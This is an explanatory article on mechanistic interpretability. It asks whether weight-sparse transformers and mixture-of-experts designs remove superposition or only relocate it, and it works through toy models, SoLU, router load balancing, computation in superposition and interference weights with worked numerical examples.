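# Weight-sparse transformers and single-meaning experts: is superposition removed or only moved?

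## What are superposition, weight sparsity and expert routing?

Superposition occurs when a neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. The properties then share neurons, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks) consider one likely reason a language model's neurons are so hard to interpret. Much of their work tries to separate the properties after a model has been trained, but two other approaches change the model itself. Weight-sparse transformers set nearly all of their weights to zero. Some mixture-of-experts models divide parts of the network into many small pieces, called experts, each of which should ideally carry one meaning. It is an open question whether these designs remove superposition or only move it to parts of the model they leave unconstrained.

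### The transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. This vector is called the residual stream, and its entries are called channels. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it.

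A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions in the text. It compares a "query" computed at the current token with "keys" computed at the current and earlier tokens, and brings in an average of those tokens' "values", weighted by how well each key matches the query. The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The function's outputs are the activations of the MLP's neurons. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

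Pretraining adjusts all these weights until the model predicts a large body of text well. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) use this loss to measure capability in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

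### Features that share dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "inside a quoted string". The term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and used the third, which says that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

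Elhage and colleagues argue that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its feature's strength. To read a feature back, one takes the inner product of the vector with that feature's direction. If all the directions are orthogonal (at right angles to each other), this readout returns only that feature's strength. But a space of n dimensions has room for only n orthogonal directions, so if there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Interference is the false signal that one feature then produces in the readout of another. The overlaps can be small, because the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with n.

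To show that networks do this, Elhage and colleagues trained a very small model on artificial data. The input x is a list of n features. Each is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a learned offset, or bias. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with a heavier weight on the more important features. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, so the entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the inner product of the directions of features i and j. The diagonal entries show how strongly each feature contributes to its own output, and the off-diagonal entries show how much of one feature leaks into the output of another. Perfect storage would make WᵀW the identity matrix,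 which is impossible when m is smaller than n. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the leakage. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, the squares of the off-diagonal entries add up to at least d(d − m)/m. A network that represents all d features at full length therefore has some interference when d is greater than m, though this interference does not always do harm.

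The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let W = [1, −1], so that the features point in opposite directions and h is simply x₁ − x₂. Then

WᵀW = [ 1 −1 ; −1 1 ]

and, with b = 0, the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Suppose only the first feature is present, with x = (0.8, 0). The single stored number is 0.8. The first output is 0.8, as it should be; the second would be −0.8, pure interference, but the ReLU cuts it to zero. The input (0, 0.5) comes back correctly in the same way. Only when both features are present does the scheme fail: (0.8, 0.5) leaves 0.3 in the hidden dimension, and the output is (0.3, 0).

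Shi and colleagues calculate how much sharing a dimension between two features helps when each is independently on with probability p and otherwise off. A network that keeps the first feature and always outputs "off" for the second has an expected squared error of p. A network that shares the dimension gets both features wrong, but only when both are on, so its expected squared error is 2p². With p = 0.05, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and by a larger factor the rarer the features are.

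The ReLU is essential. Without it, the best linear readout of the shared dimension recovers half the variance of each feature, however rare the features become. With it, the share recovered is about 95 per cent at p = 0.05 and approaches 100 per cent as p falls. Elhage and colleagues explain that when features are sparse enough, nearly all the loss comes from inputs with at most one active feature, and on those inputs the ReLU removes negative interference without adding error. A slightly negative bias b also removes small positive interference.

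How the trained model stores features depends on how rare they are. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the model five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in the pentagon overlap positively (the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31), and the negative bias offsets the resulting interference.

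They also measured how much room a feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. This "feature dimensionality" is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself, 1/2 for a member of an opposite pair, 2/5 in a pentagon, and 0 for a feature that the model has not learned.

Superposition can occur in computation as well as storage. The same paper reports small networks that compute the absolute values of their inputs with fewer neurons than inputs. These networks perform more operations than they have neurons, so the operations share neurons. Elhage and colleagues conjecture that ordinary networks noisily simulate much larger, very sparse networks, but they say it is very unclear how far the toy results carry over to real networks.

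### Overlapping features and misaligned features

A neuron is monosemantic if it has one meaning and polysemantic if it has several unrelated ones. The same terms apply to weights and experts. Polysemantic neurons are common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (Lawrence Chan, 2024) cites an attempt to explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. Short descriptions accounted for more than half the variance of only 5,203 of them. Chan describes polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one explanation for it, though people often treat the two as the same thing.

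Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In a space of two neurons, if one feature lies along the direction (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), each neuron has one meaning. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. There is still no superposition, because the two features have two dimensions to occupy and the inner product of their directions is still zero. Neither feature interferes with the other, and rotating back restores the first arrangement. The features are orthogonal but not *basis-aligned*, meaning that they do not line up with individual neurons.

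Chan gives a less artificial example. A small ReLU network can naturally multiply two numbers x and y by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find neurons that respond to changes in either, although the problem has only two dimensions. Chan still thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial share of polysemanticity in practice, and admits he has not concretely demonstrated polysemanticity without superposition in a real model.

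Asking about alignment makes sense only in some parts of a model. In an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' directions special and gives features some incentive to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream of an ordinary transformer has no privileged basis, because one could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same model with different channels. Superposition can occur in either place, since it depends only on the angles between features.

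For this reason Shi and colleagues adopt a definition that does not mention neurons. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature to within a set tolerance. The second condition excludes overlapping directions from which the features cannot be recovered. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) correctly distinguishes overlap from alignment, but then uses "more monosemantic" to mean "less superposition". Its results therefore concern overlap and do not establish that any single neuron has one meaning.

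Researchers usually look for features in a trained model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to reconstruct an activation vector by combining a few entries from a dictionary. The dictionary has more entries than the vector has dimensions. Ideally each entry is one feature, but good scores do not guarantee this. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

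### Three kinds of sparsity

"Sparse" has so far described the data: most features are absent from most inputs. The word also describes three different properties of a model.

Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active on a given input. The active neurons change from token to token, and the connections between neurons may all be used at some point.

Weight sparsity means that most entries of the weight matrices are exactly zero. A zero weight means that a connection is missing for every input. Gao and colleagues train such models because they reason that a neuron with few connections has little ability to spread a concept over many channels. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. These models also have mild activation sparsity, with 1 activation in 4 nonzero.

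Expert sparsity means that only a few of a model's experts run on each token. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that such a model can use as little as 2 to 15 per cent of its parameters per token. Expert sparsity differs from weight sparsity, and Gao and colleagues point out that an ordinary mixture of experts is weight-dense, because almost all its weights are nonzero. An expert that is inactive on one token can run in full on the next. Inside it, every neuron connects to every channel of the residual stream, so the expert's wiring does not prevent superposition.

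Papers use the names for these kinds of sparsity inconsistently. Chaudhari and colleagues call expert sparsity "network sparsity", which increases as the ratio of active to total experts falls. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) uses "activation sparsity" for the ratio of total to active expert parameters, which does not measure how many neurons fire.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

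In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) transformer, a set of smaller MLPs, called experts, replaces the single MLP in some or all layers, and a learned router chooses which of them run for each token. Li and colleagues describe the design as standard in large language models. Its appeal is that it adds parameters without adding much computation. For example, 64 experts that are each an eighth as wide as the ordinary MLP, with 8 running per token, use about as much arithmetic as one ordinary MLP but hold the parameters of eight.

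Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced the sparsely gated form of the layer, in a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, set it out as follows. For a token with vector x and N experts E₁ to E_N, the router multiplies x by its own weight matrix Wᵣ to get one score, or logit, per expert:

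h(x) = Wᵣ x

A softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ(x) = exp(h(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(h(x)ⱼ)

The layer keeps the set T of the k experts with the highest values, runs only those, and adds up their outputs with the same values as weights:

y = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the experts i in T

With four experts and logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the softmax gives about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the output is 0.64 times that of the first expert plus 0.24 times that of the second, and the other two experts are not run. Shazeer and colleagues instead added random noise to the logits, chose the top k, and then applied the softmax to only those. Without the noise, the two weights here would be 0.73 and 0.27, which add up to one.

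Left alone, a router tends to settle on a handful of experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the imbalance feeds on itself: the favoured experts get more training, become better, and so attract still more tokens. The common remedy is an additional term in the training loss. In the version of Fedus and colleagues, who send each token to one expert only, it is

α · N · Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives to expert i over the same batch, and α is a small constant, 0.01 in their experiments. With four experts and perfectly even routing, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/4 and the term equals α. If the router sends every token to one expert with full confidence, it equals 4α. The fractions fᵢ come from a hard choice and have no usable gradient, so training works through the Pᵢ: it lowers the router's probability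 for each expert in proportion to the tokens which that expert has just received.

Li and colleagues also describe a "loss-free" alternative from DeepSeek's developers, which gives each expert a bias and adjusts it slightly at every training step to even out the load across experts. They report that the DeepSeek team found the biases were not enough alone and combined them with a weaker version of the loss term.

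Either way, the correction depends on how many tokens an expert receives, not on what those tokens have in common. A router can therefore balance its load perfectly and still send unrelated tokens, such as closing brackets and river names, to the same expert.

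## How could one tell removed superposition from moved superposition?

Finding superposition in a weight-sparse or mixture-of-experts model does not show that the design moved it there, since an ordinary transformer may have just as much in the same place. Relocation is a claim about a comparison. Take a constrained model C and a baseline B with the same pretraining loss. Divide each into the part that the design constrains and the rest, and let s measure the superposition in a part, for example as the sum of the squared overlaps between feature directions. The design has removed superposition if

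s(C, constrained) < s(B, constrained) and s(C, rest) ≤ s(B, rest)

and has relocated it if

s(C, constrained) < s(B, constrained) but s(C, rest) > s(B, rest).

Removal in this sense can be partial, because some superposition may remain in the constrained part.

The losses have to match because a model can also lower its superposition by representing fewer features, as the five-feature toy model did when it dropped three of them. Equal loss makes such omissions less likely but does not rule them out, since two models can have the same average loss while doing well on different text. Gao and colleagues found that largely the same tokens are hard for their sparse and dense models, which is some evidence against this. Equal loss also does not control for width. If C has more neurons than B, it has more orthogonal directions available for features, so it can lose superposition without hiding any.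 That would be real removal, but it would require a larger model.

A higher s in the unconstrained part of C would be direct evidence that superposition has moved. Restricting that part could provide indirect evidence, because if features are hidden there, the restriction should raise C's loss by more than the same restriction raises B's. If neither effect appeared, and neurons or experts kept their supposed meaning when weakly active as well as when strongly active, that would be evidence that superposition has not moved.

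### Softmax Linear Units, a precedent from 2022

Shortly before their work on toy models, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to reduce superposition in the MLP by changing its nonlinear function. The usual function in their models, GeLU, is a smooth relative of the ReLU and acts on each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with one that makes neurons compete:

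SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x lists the inputs to all the neurons in the layer, and the multiplication is entry by entry. With four neurons, (4, 0, 0, 0) passes through almost unchanged, while every entry of (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter. In (4, 1, 4, 1), the large values push the small ones nearly to zero. A feature with its own neuron is therefore preserved, while one spread over many neurons shrinks, which should make training more likely to align features with neurons.

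On its own, the new function seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after it, a standard step that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. They hoped this would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. The change restored the lost performance, and each model, from 1 layer up to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), matched a baseline between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size.

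To measure interpretability, evaluators examined 60 neurons from the new model and 60 from the baseline at each of five sizes. The evaluators were some of the paper's authors, but they did not know which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading the texts that activated it most, and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, about 60 per cent of the new model's neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35 per cent of the baseline's. At 64 layers, the shares were 42 per cent for the new model and 33 per cent for the baseline. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the two, so the normalisation may account for part of the gain.

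The LayerNorm was another reason for their suspicion. Multiplying its input by any positive number leaves its output unchanged, so it can undo the shrinking. For example, the activation function turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). At this point, the second pattern is a tenth as strong as the first. LayerNorm then produces (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which have the same length. A strong neuron still dominates within a single vector, but when no neuron-aligned feature is present, features spread across several neurons reach the next layer at full strength. The evaluators had judged neurons by their activations before the LayerNorm, where such features are faint.

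Elhage and colleagues looked for these features by comparing texts at many levels of activation, before and after the LayerNorm. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. One researcher informally sorted about a thousand examples for it, without blinding, and found that after the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The group still considered the design an improvement because they could understand many more features than before, but they warned that it could give a false sense of understanding all of them.

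This evidence suggests that superposition was moved, but it is incomplete. The losses did match. The recovery in performance fits the idea that the LayerNorm let superposition back in, but the LayerNorm may also have helped training, as Elhage and colleagues first intended, and they attribute only "at least part" of the recovery to superposition. The "left" and "right" test compares two points in one model, so it suggests that hidden features exist but doesn't show that there are more of them than in an ordinary MLP. In a later note, the group became more pessimistic about their 80 per cent measure, because a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to its weak ones, particularly once a design optimises for clean strong activations. The same doubt applies to any sparse model or expert that researchers judge by its top examples.

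### The parts a constraint leaves free

Weight-sparse transformers also normalise their activations. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries without subtracting the mean. Zeros therefore stay zero, but a faint pattern can still become strong. They also exempt one dense component from the sparsity constraint, a table with an entry for every pair of current and next tokens, so that the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which. Pairs don't need to share space in the table because each has its own entry, but a baseline without such a table would have to store this information in its other weights.

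Superposition could also move into the strength of activations. In one weight-sparse transformer circuit, the strength of a single channel's activation indicates how deeply a list is nested. That is one graded feature rather than superposition, but weak activations of a channel could in principle represent one feature and strong activations another. A description of only when the channel is on or off would miss this.

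Combinations of nodes are the most important thing to check, because the constraint limits the number of weights but not what several nodes do together. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that in their more complex circuits, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also perform other tasks, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition across small groups of nodes may be inherently advantageous. In a few cases, they simplified a circuit by merging nodes that looked redundant into one rescaled node. They caution that merging can hide superposition, though they think it was probably harmless in these cases.

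The router is the obvious free part of a mixture of experts. It reads the residual stream along one direction per expert, and these directions cannot all be orthogonal if there are more experts than channels. Features could also correspond to sets of experts. A router that picks 8 experts out of 64 has about 4.4 billion possible sets, so the set could be informative even if each expert in it were ambiguous. Since a dense transformer has no router, the baseline for this part has to be another mixture of experts, for example one with fewer and larger experts and the same loss. Some designs also save memory by assembling many experts from shared matrices. Experts that look separate may then depend on the same stored numbers, so one also has to check the shared matrices for overlap.

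### A shared code made of sparse weights

An invented example, not a circuit from a trained model, shows how a combination of neurons can carry superposition even when most weights are zero. Six neurons form 15 different pairs. Give each of 15 on-or-off features its own pair, and let a feature add 1 to both of its neurons when it is on. This takes 2 write weights per feature, or 30 nonzero weights out of a possible 90. To read the feature assigned to neurons i and j, compute

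ReLU(aᵢ + aⱼ − 1)

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i.

If only feature (1,2) is on, the activations are (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The readout for (1,2) gives 1. The readout for (1,3), which shares a neuron with it, gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and all the others give 0. If (3,4) is on at the same time, the activations are (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). Both features still read 1, but so do four features that are absent, namely (1,3), (1,4), (2,3) and (2,4). When each feature is on 1 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, two or more are on together in only about 1 per cent of inputs.

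Fifteen separate neurons would need only 15 write weights, would halve the number of read weights, and would keep every feature distinct. Superposition saves width in this example but uses more nonzero weights, so whether training favours it should depend on which is scarcer. Gao and colleagues can widen their models while holding the number of nonzero weights constant, which makes nonzero weights the scarcer resource and favours separate neurons.

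The number of connections per neuron is more informative than the percentage of zeros, because a layer can mix many features in each neuron even when almost all its weights are zero. With n neurons, the pair code holds n(n − 1)/2 features, and the fraction of nonzero write weights is 2/n. A layer of 2,000 neurons could hold almost two million features with 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero, the density of the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained. Each neuron would then have 1,999 meanings and 1,999 incoming connections. A neuron that reads from 2,000 channels at the same density has about two connections, which leaves much less room for a code of this kind unless the channels themselves already mix features.

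### Computation in superposition

The pair code only stores features, but networks can also share neurons between operations. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a network that receives m on-or-off features, only a few of which are on at once, and must make it possible to read off, for every pair, whether both are on. For 100 features there are 4,950 pairs. The straightforward solution gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The result is 1 only when both features are on, so each neuron has one meaning.

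Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features. Each input weight is 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, and each neuron has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both features 3 and 8 shows whether both are on. If they are, all of these neurons are active. Otherwise, a neuron in the group is active only when enough other active features fall in its subset, which is rare, and averaging keeps the error small. Each neuron helps detect many pairs, so it has no single meaning. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes the same problem as one in which sparse inputs let a model reuse its weights for unrelated calculations.

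For a fixed error, the number of neurons in this construction grows only as a power of log m. If the input features are themselves in superposition, Hänni and colleagues put the number at roughly m^(2/3), again ignoring logarithmic factors. These results are about very large m. Their proof uses on the order of (log m)⁸ neurons. Ignoring constant factors, that is about five million neurons for m = 1,000, ten times as many as one neuron per pair of features. The construction uses fewer than one neuron per pair only above about 10,000 features.

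Most of the input weights in this construction are zero. For a layer of d neurons, p is (log m)²/√d, so the layer becomes sparser as it widens. A weight-sparse layer can therefore compute in superposition. When m is large enough, it also needs fewer nonzero input weights than the straightforward solution, about m(log m)⁶ rather than m². Reading the answers takes more weights, since each answer is an average over about (log m)⁴ neurons, while the straightforward solution reads one. In the pair code, sharing neurons required more weights; here that is true of the readout but not of the input. Gao and colleagues speculate that expert sparsity could help, because a model that does not use every parameter on every token might be able to have more nonzero weights before it starts computing in superposition.

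Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already represents every pairwise AND in a readable form. A feature may therefore be readable from a model's activations even if the model never uses it, which makes it harder to show that superposition has moved. If a researcher recovers many features by training a simple classifier on a router's inputs, the model may not use them there, and only an ablation can show whether it depends on them.

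The theory assumes that features are binary and rare, and Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their way of looking at networks could turn out to be "thoroughly confused". *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) claims the first lower bounds on how small superposition can make a network that computes a given set of features.

### Interference weights

When features share dimensions, the connections between them get mixed up too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this weight superposition in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. The effective connection between two features, or virtual weight, is the product of the weights along the path that joins them, summed over all the dimensions the path runs through. In the pair code, each feature connects with strength 2 to itself, with strength 1 to the eight features that share a neuron with it, and with strength 0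 to the other six. The 30 write weights and 30 read weights create 120 interference weights, which are effective connections between different features that do nothing useful.

Olah and colleagues studied interference weights in the toy model of the previous section, with 100 features in 20 dimensions and each feature on 2 per cent of the time. They consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between each effective weight and the weight that an ideal model without the bottleneck would have. The second counts an effective weight as interference if removing it does not make the loss worse. They also trained the model twice from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in the two models were unrelated. Training a model twice could therefore help to distinguish useful weights from interference.

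Size alone does not always separate useful weights from interfering ones. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a less trivial circuit to imitate, the two kinds overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. Olah and colleagues describe all this as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it.

In a follow-up from Anthropic, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code, and looked for interference weights in it. To separate the features in its MLP, they fitted a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the MLP's output from its input. They multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. They estimated each virtual weight's effectiveness,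 meaning how much it changes the model's predictions. For samples of these weights, they also measured helpfulness, the average rise in loss when they removed the weight.

Turner and colleagues' main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict a final "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It seldom matters much because other paths usually outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". They believe they are the first to demonstrate an interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the loss.

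Removing the least effective 70 per cent of virtual weights raised the loss of 3.38 by only about 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but large weights were not reliably useful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half (47.6 per cent) had a positive average helpfulness. In total, the helpful weights in this sample lowered the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it.

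One could apply the measure from these results to the relocation question by comparing virtual weights in a weight-sparse model and a dense model of equal loss. Turner and colleagues measured only a dense model, and helpfulness takes a lot of compute to calculate even at that size. They also suspect that describing the model with different features would leave fewer useful weights, since several of their transcoder's features are polysemantic and the attention heads probably are too. The connection from "IN" to "utions" does not depend on the transcoder, because it runs directly from an input token to an output token.

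## How are weight-sparse transformers trained, and why should that untangle them?

Weight-sparse training is ordinary training with one added step, which sets the smallest weights to zero after every update. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published their version in November 2025, and it became a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026.

### Keeping only the largest weights

In ordinary training, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and an algorithm calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss. An optimiser then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gao and colleagues use a common optimiser, AdamW, and after each update they keep a set number of the largest entries in every weight matrix, measured by absolute size, and set the others to zero. They also make the biases sparse, as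 well as the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions.

Suppose a matrix has four weights, (0.9, −0.5, 0, 0), and may keep only the two largest in magnitude after each update. If the next update adds (−0.05, 0.2, −0.1, 0.4), the result is (0.85, −0.3, −0.1, 0.4), and the matrix becomes (0.85, 0, 0, 0.4). The fourth connection has replaced the second. Real updates are much smaller, but a missing connection can still return only if a single update makes its weight larger in magnitude than the smallest weight the matrix would otherwise keep.

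The optimiser makes it easier for zeroed connections to return because it keeps running averages of the gradient for every weight, including those at zero. When the group discarded many of these averages to save memory, training got noticeably worse. The optimiser's constant ε probably also affects which connections return. AdamW divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size plus ε. With the usual ε of about 10⁻⁸, weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. The group sets ε to 0.1, so weights with small gradients move less, which should make it harder for weights that barely affect the loss to return.

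Training starts with all the weights in use. The number kept then falls linearly over the first half of training, or over the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models, and stays fixed after that. With a target of 1 weight in 1,000, about half the weights remain halfway through this decline and about 1 in 90 remain after 99 per cent of it, so the final 1 per cent removes about nine-tenths of the weights still left. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication with two-layer models, found a slightly lower loss with an exponential decline, which removes the same proportion of the remaining weights in each equal period.

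Sparser models need larger learning rates, so that the optimiser takes bigger steps. Gao and colleagues therefore multiply an ordinary learning-rate schedule by 1/√L0, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights. Keeping only 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero makes this factor about 32 times larger than in a full model. Without this scaling, gradually reducing the number of nonzero weights brought no benefit. A bug also made the biases and token matrices become sparse within a few steps in the middle of training. Fixing it seemed to make loss and interpretability very slightly worse, so the group left it in.

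Because the model begins dense, it could develop superposition early and keep traces of it. The group found that removing weights gradually helps training substantially, but that some schedules which remove most weights in the first few steps reach a similar final loss. Nobody seems to have compared feature overlap in models trained in these two ways. That comparison would show whether the dense phase leaves any superposition behind.

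The group also tried an older method, in which the loss includes a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights. On a toy language task, this gave a slightly higher loss than keeping only the largest weights at every level of sparsity, and often all the weights went to zero and the model stopped learning. Keeping the largest weights avoids this because the number kept is fixed in advance.

### The model and its data

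The architecture is close to GPT-2's. Most of the models have 8 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 channels and a context of 256 tokens. Each attention head has 16 dimensions, so each layer has 128 heads if they divide the stream's width between them. Heads this small run inefficiently, but Gao and colleagues had the impression that they were more monosemantic. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports training models of this shape in the same way, with MLPs of 8,192 neurons. These models have about 416 million parameters, so if 1 in 1,000 were nonzero, each model would have roughly 400,000 nonzero weights.

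Some of the models have an attention sink, a learned number added to the denominator of each head's softmax. This lets a head give little weight to every token when none has useful information. The sink made the attention circuits cleaner and hardly changed the loss. Most of the models get no explicit information about token positions, and omitting it also made little difference to the loss. Some earlier models stored positions in separate channels that later layers could read but not overwrite. The group found that this improved interpretability by making activations within the heads sparser.

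The training text is Python code written by two of OpenAI's language models. It consists of 10 billion tokens of especially simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python, though some smaller experiments used only the simple part. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens. Gao and colleagues hoped that simple code would make interesting circuits appear in small models, but did not test how much it helped. Simple code probably contains fewer features than general text, so even a dense model trained on it may need less superposition. This makes it harder to predict results on other text, though it does not undermine a comparison with a dense model trained on the same code.

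### Why few connections might separate features

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the idea as a bet that a network will be simpler if it has many more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each. If the residual stream has 2,048 channels, an MLP neuron has 2,048 possible incoming weights and as many outgoing ones. It has about 40 connections on average if 1 weight in 100 is nonzero, and about four if 1 in 1,000 is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives densities below 1 per cent as an example of sparsity at which neurons receive input from far fewer other neurons. With 90 per cent of the weights at zero, each MLP neuron would still read from about 205 channels on average.

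The group reasons that a neuron with few connections would use too many of them if it spread a feature over many channels. Suppose one neuron detects that a quoted string has opened, and five later neurons use this information. If the feature has its own channel, the model needs one weight to write it and five to read it. If the feature is spread over ten channels, it needs 10 weights to write and 50 to read.

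Weight sparsity could make a model's circuits smaller without removing any superposition, because some of this saving would come from aligning features with channels. Rotating orthogonal features so that each lies along its own channel would save weights without changing how much the features overlap. A weight-sparse model's residual stream has a privileged basis, unlike an ordinary transformer's, because rotating it away from the channels would turn many zero weights into nonzero ones.

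### Does sharing neurons save weights?

When features do overlap, the argument depends on whether sharing neurons saves resources, which Shi and colleagues point out depends on what one counts. If one counted only the neurons active on each input, a model could replace a polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones without increasing the count, because rare features would seldom activate them. Gao's group instead limits the number of nonzero weights. In the six-neuron pair code, superposition saved neurons but used more weights than giving each feature its own neuron.

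*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* supports the same conclusion for large problems. Adler and Shavit prove that, for a broad class of problems, computing m features in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters. For pairwise ANDs, their construction uses about √(m log m) neurons and m(log m)² parameters. Giving each AND its own neuron would take m neurons but only about three weights per neuron, two to read the inputs and one to pass on the answer. For a million ANDs, ignoring constant factors, superposition would reduce the neurons from a million to about 3,700 but raise the parameters from about 3 million to about 190 million.

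These figures show only the direction of the trade-off, since the constants could be large. Parameters are also not quite equivalent to nonzero weights, because the positions of the nonzero entries in a sparse matrix carry information too. Still, the figures suggest that superposition mainly saves neurons, which are plentiful in a wide weight-sparse model.

When a network reads out every answer, the construction by Hänni and colleagues needs more weights in total than separate neurons do. For large problems it needs fewer input weights, but its additional readout weights outnumber the input weights saved. When only some of the answers are needed, a network with separate neurons can leave out the others, which reduces both its input weights and its readout weights.

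There is also some experimental support. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) reports that spreading a fixed number of weights over more neurons reduces interference and improves performance. This suggests that sharing neurons is not the best use of a fixed number of weights.

However, a limit on weights does not discourage every form of superposition. In the toy model that stored two features in one dimension, each feature needed one weight to write it and one to read it, the same as if it had its own dimension. Sharing a dimension helps only when dimensions are scarce, so a wide enough model should gain nothing from it.

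It is unclear whether 2,048 channels are enough. Sparse autoencoder dictionaries often have millions of entries, and Gao and colleagues suggest that models closer to that width might lose the remaining polysemantic nodes. Setting weights to zero does not add channels to the stream. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a stream with too few dimensions would force the connections between features to overlap even if researchers knew every feature perfectly.

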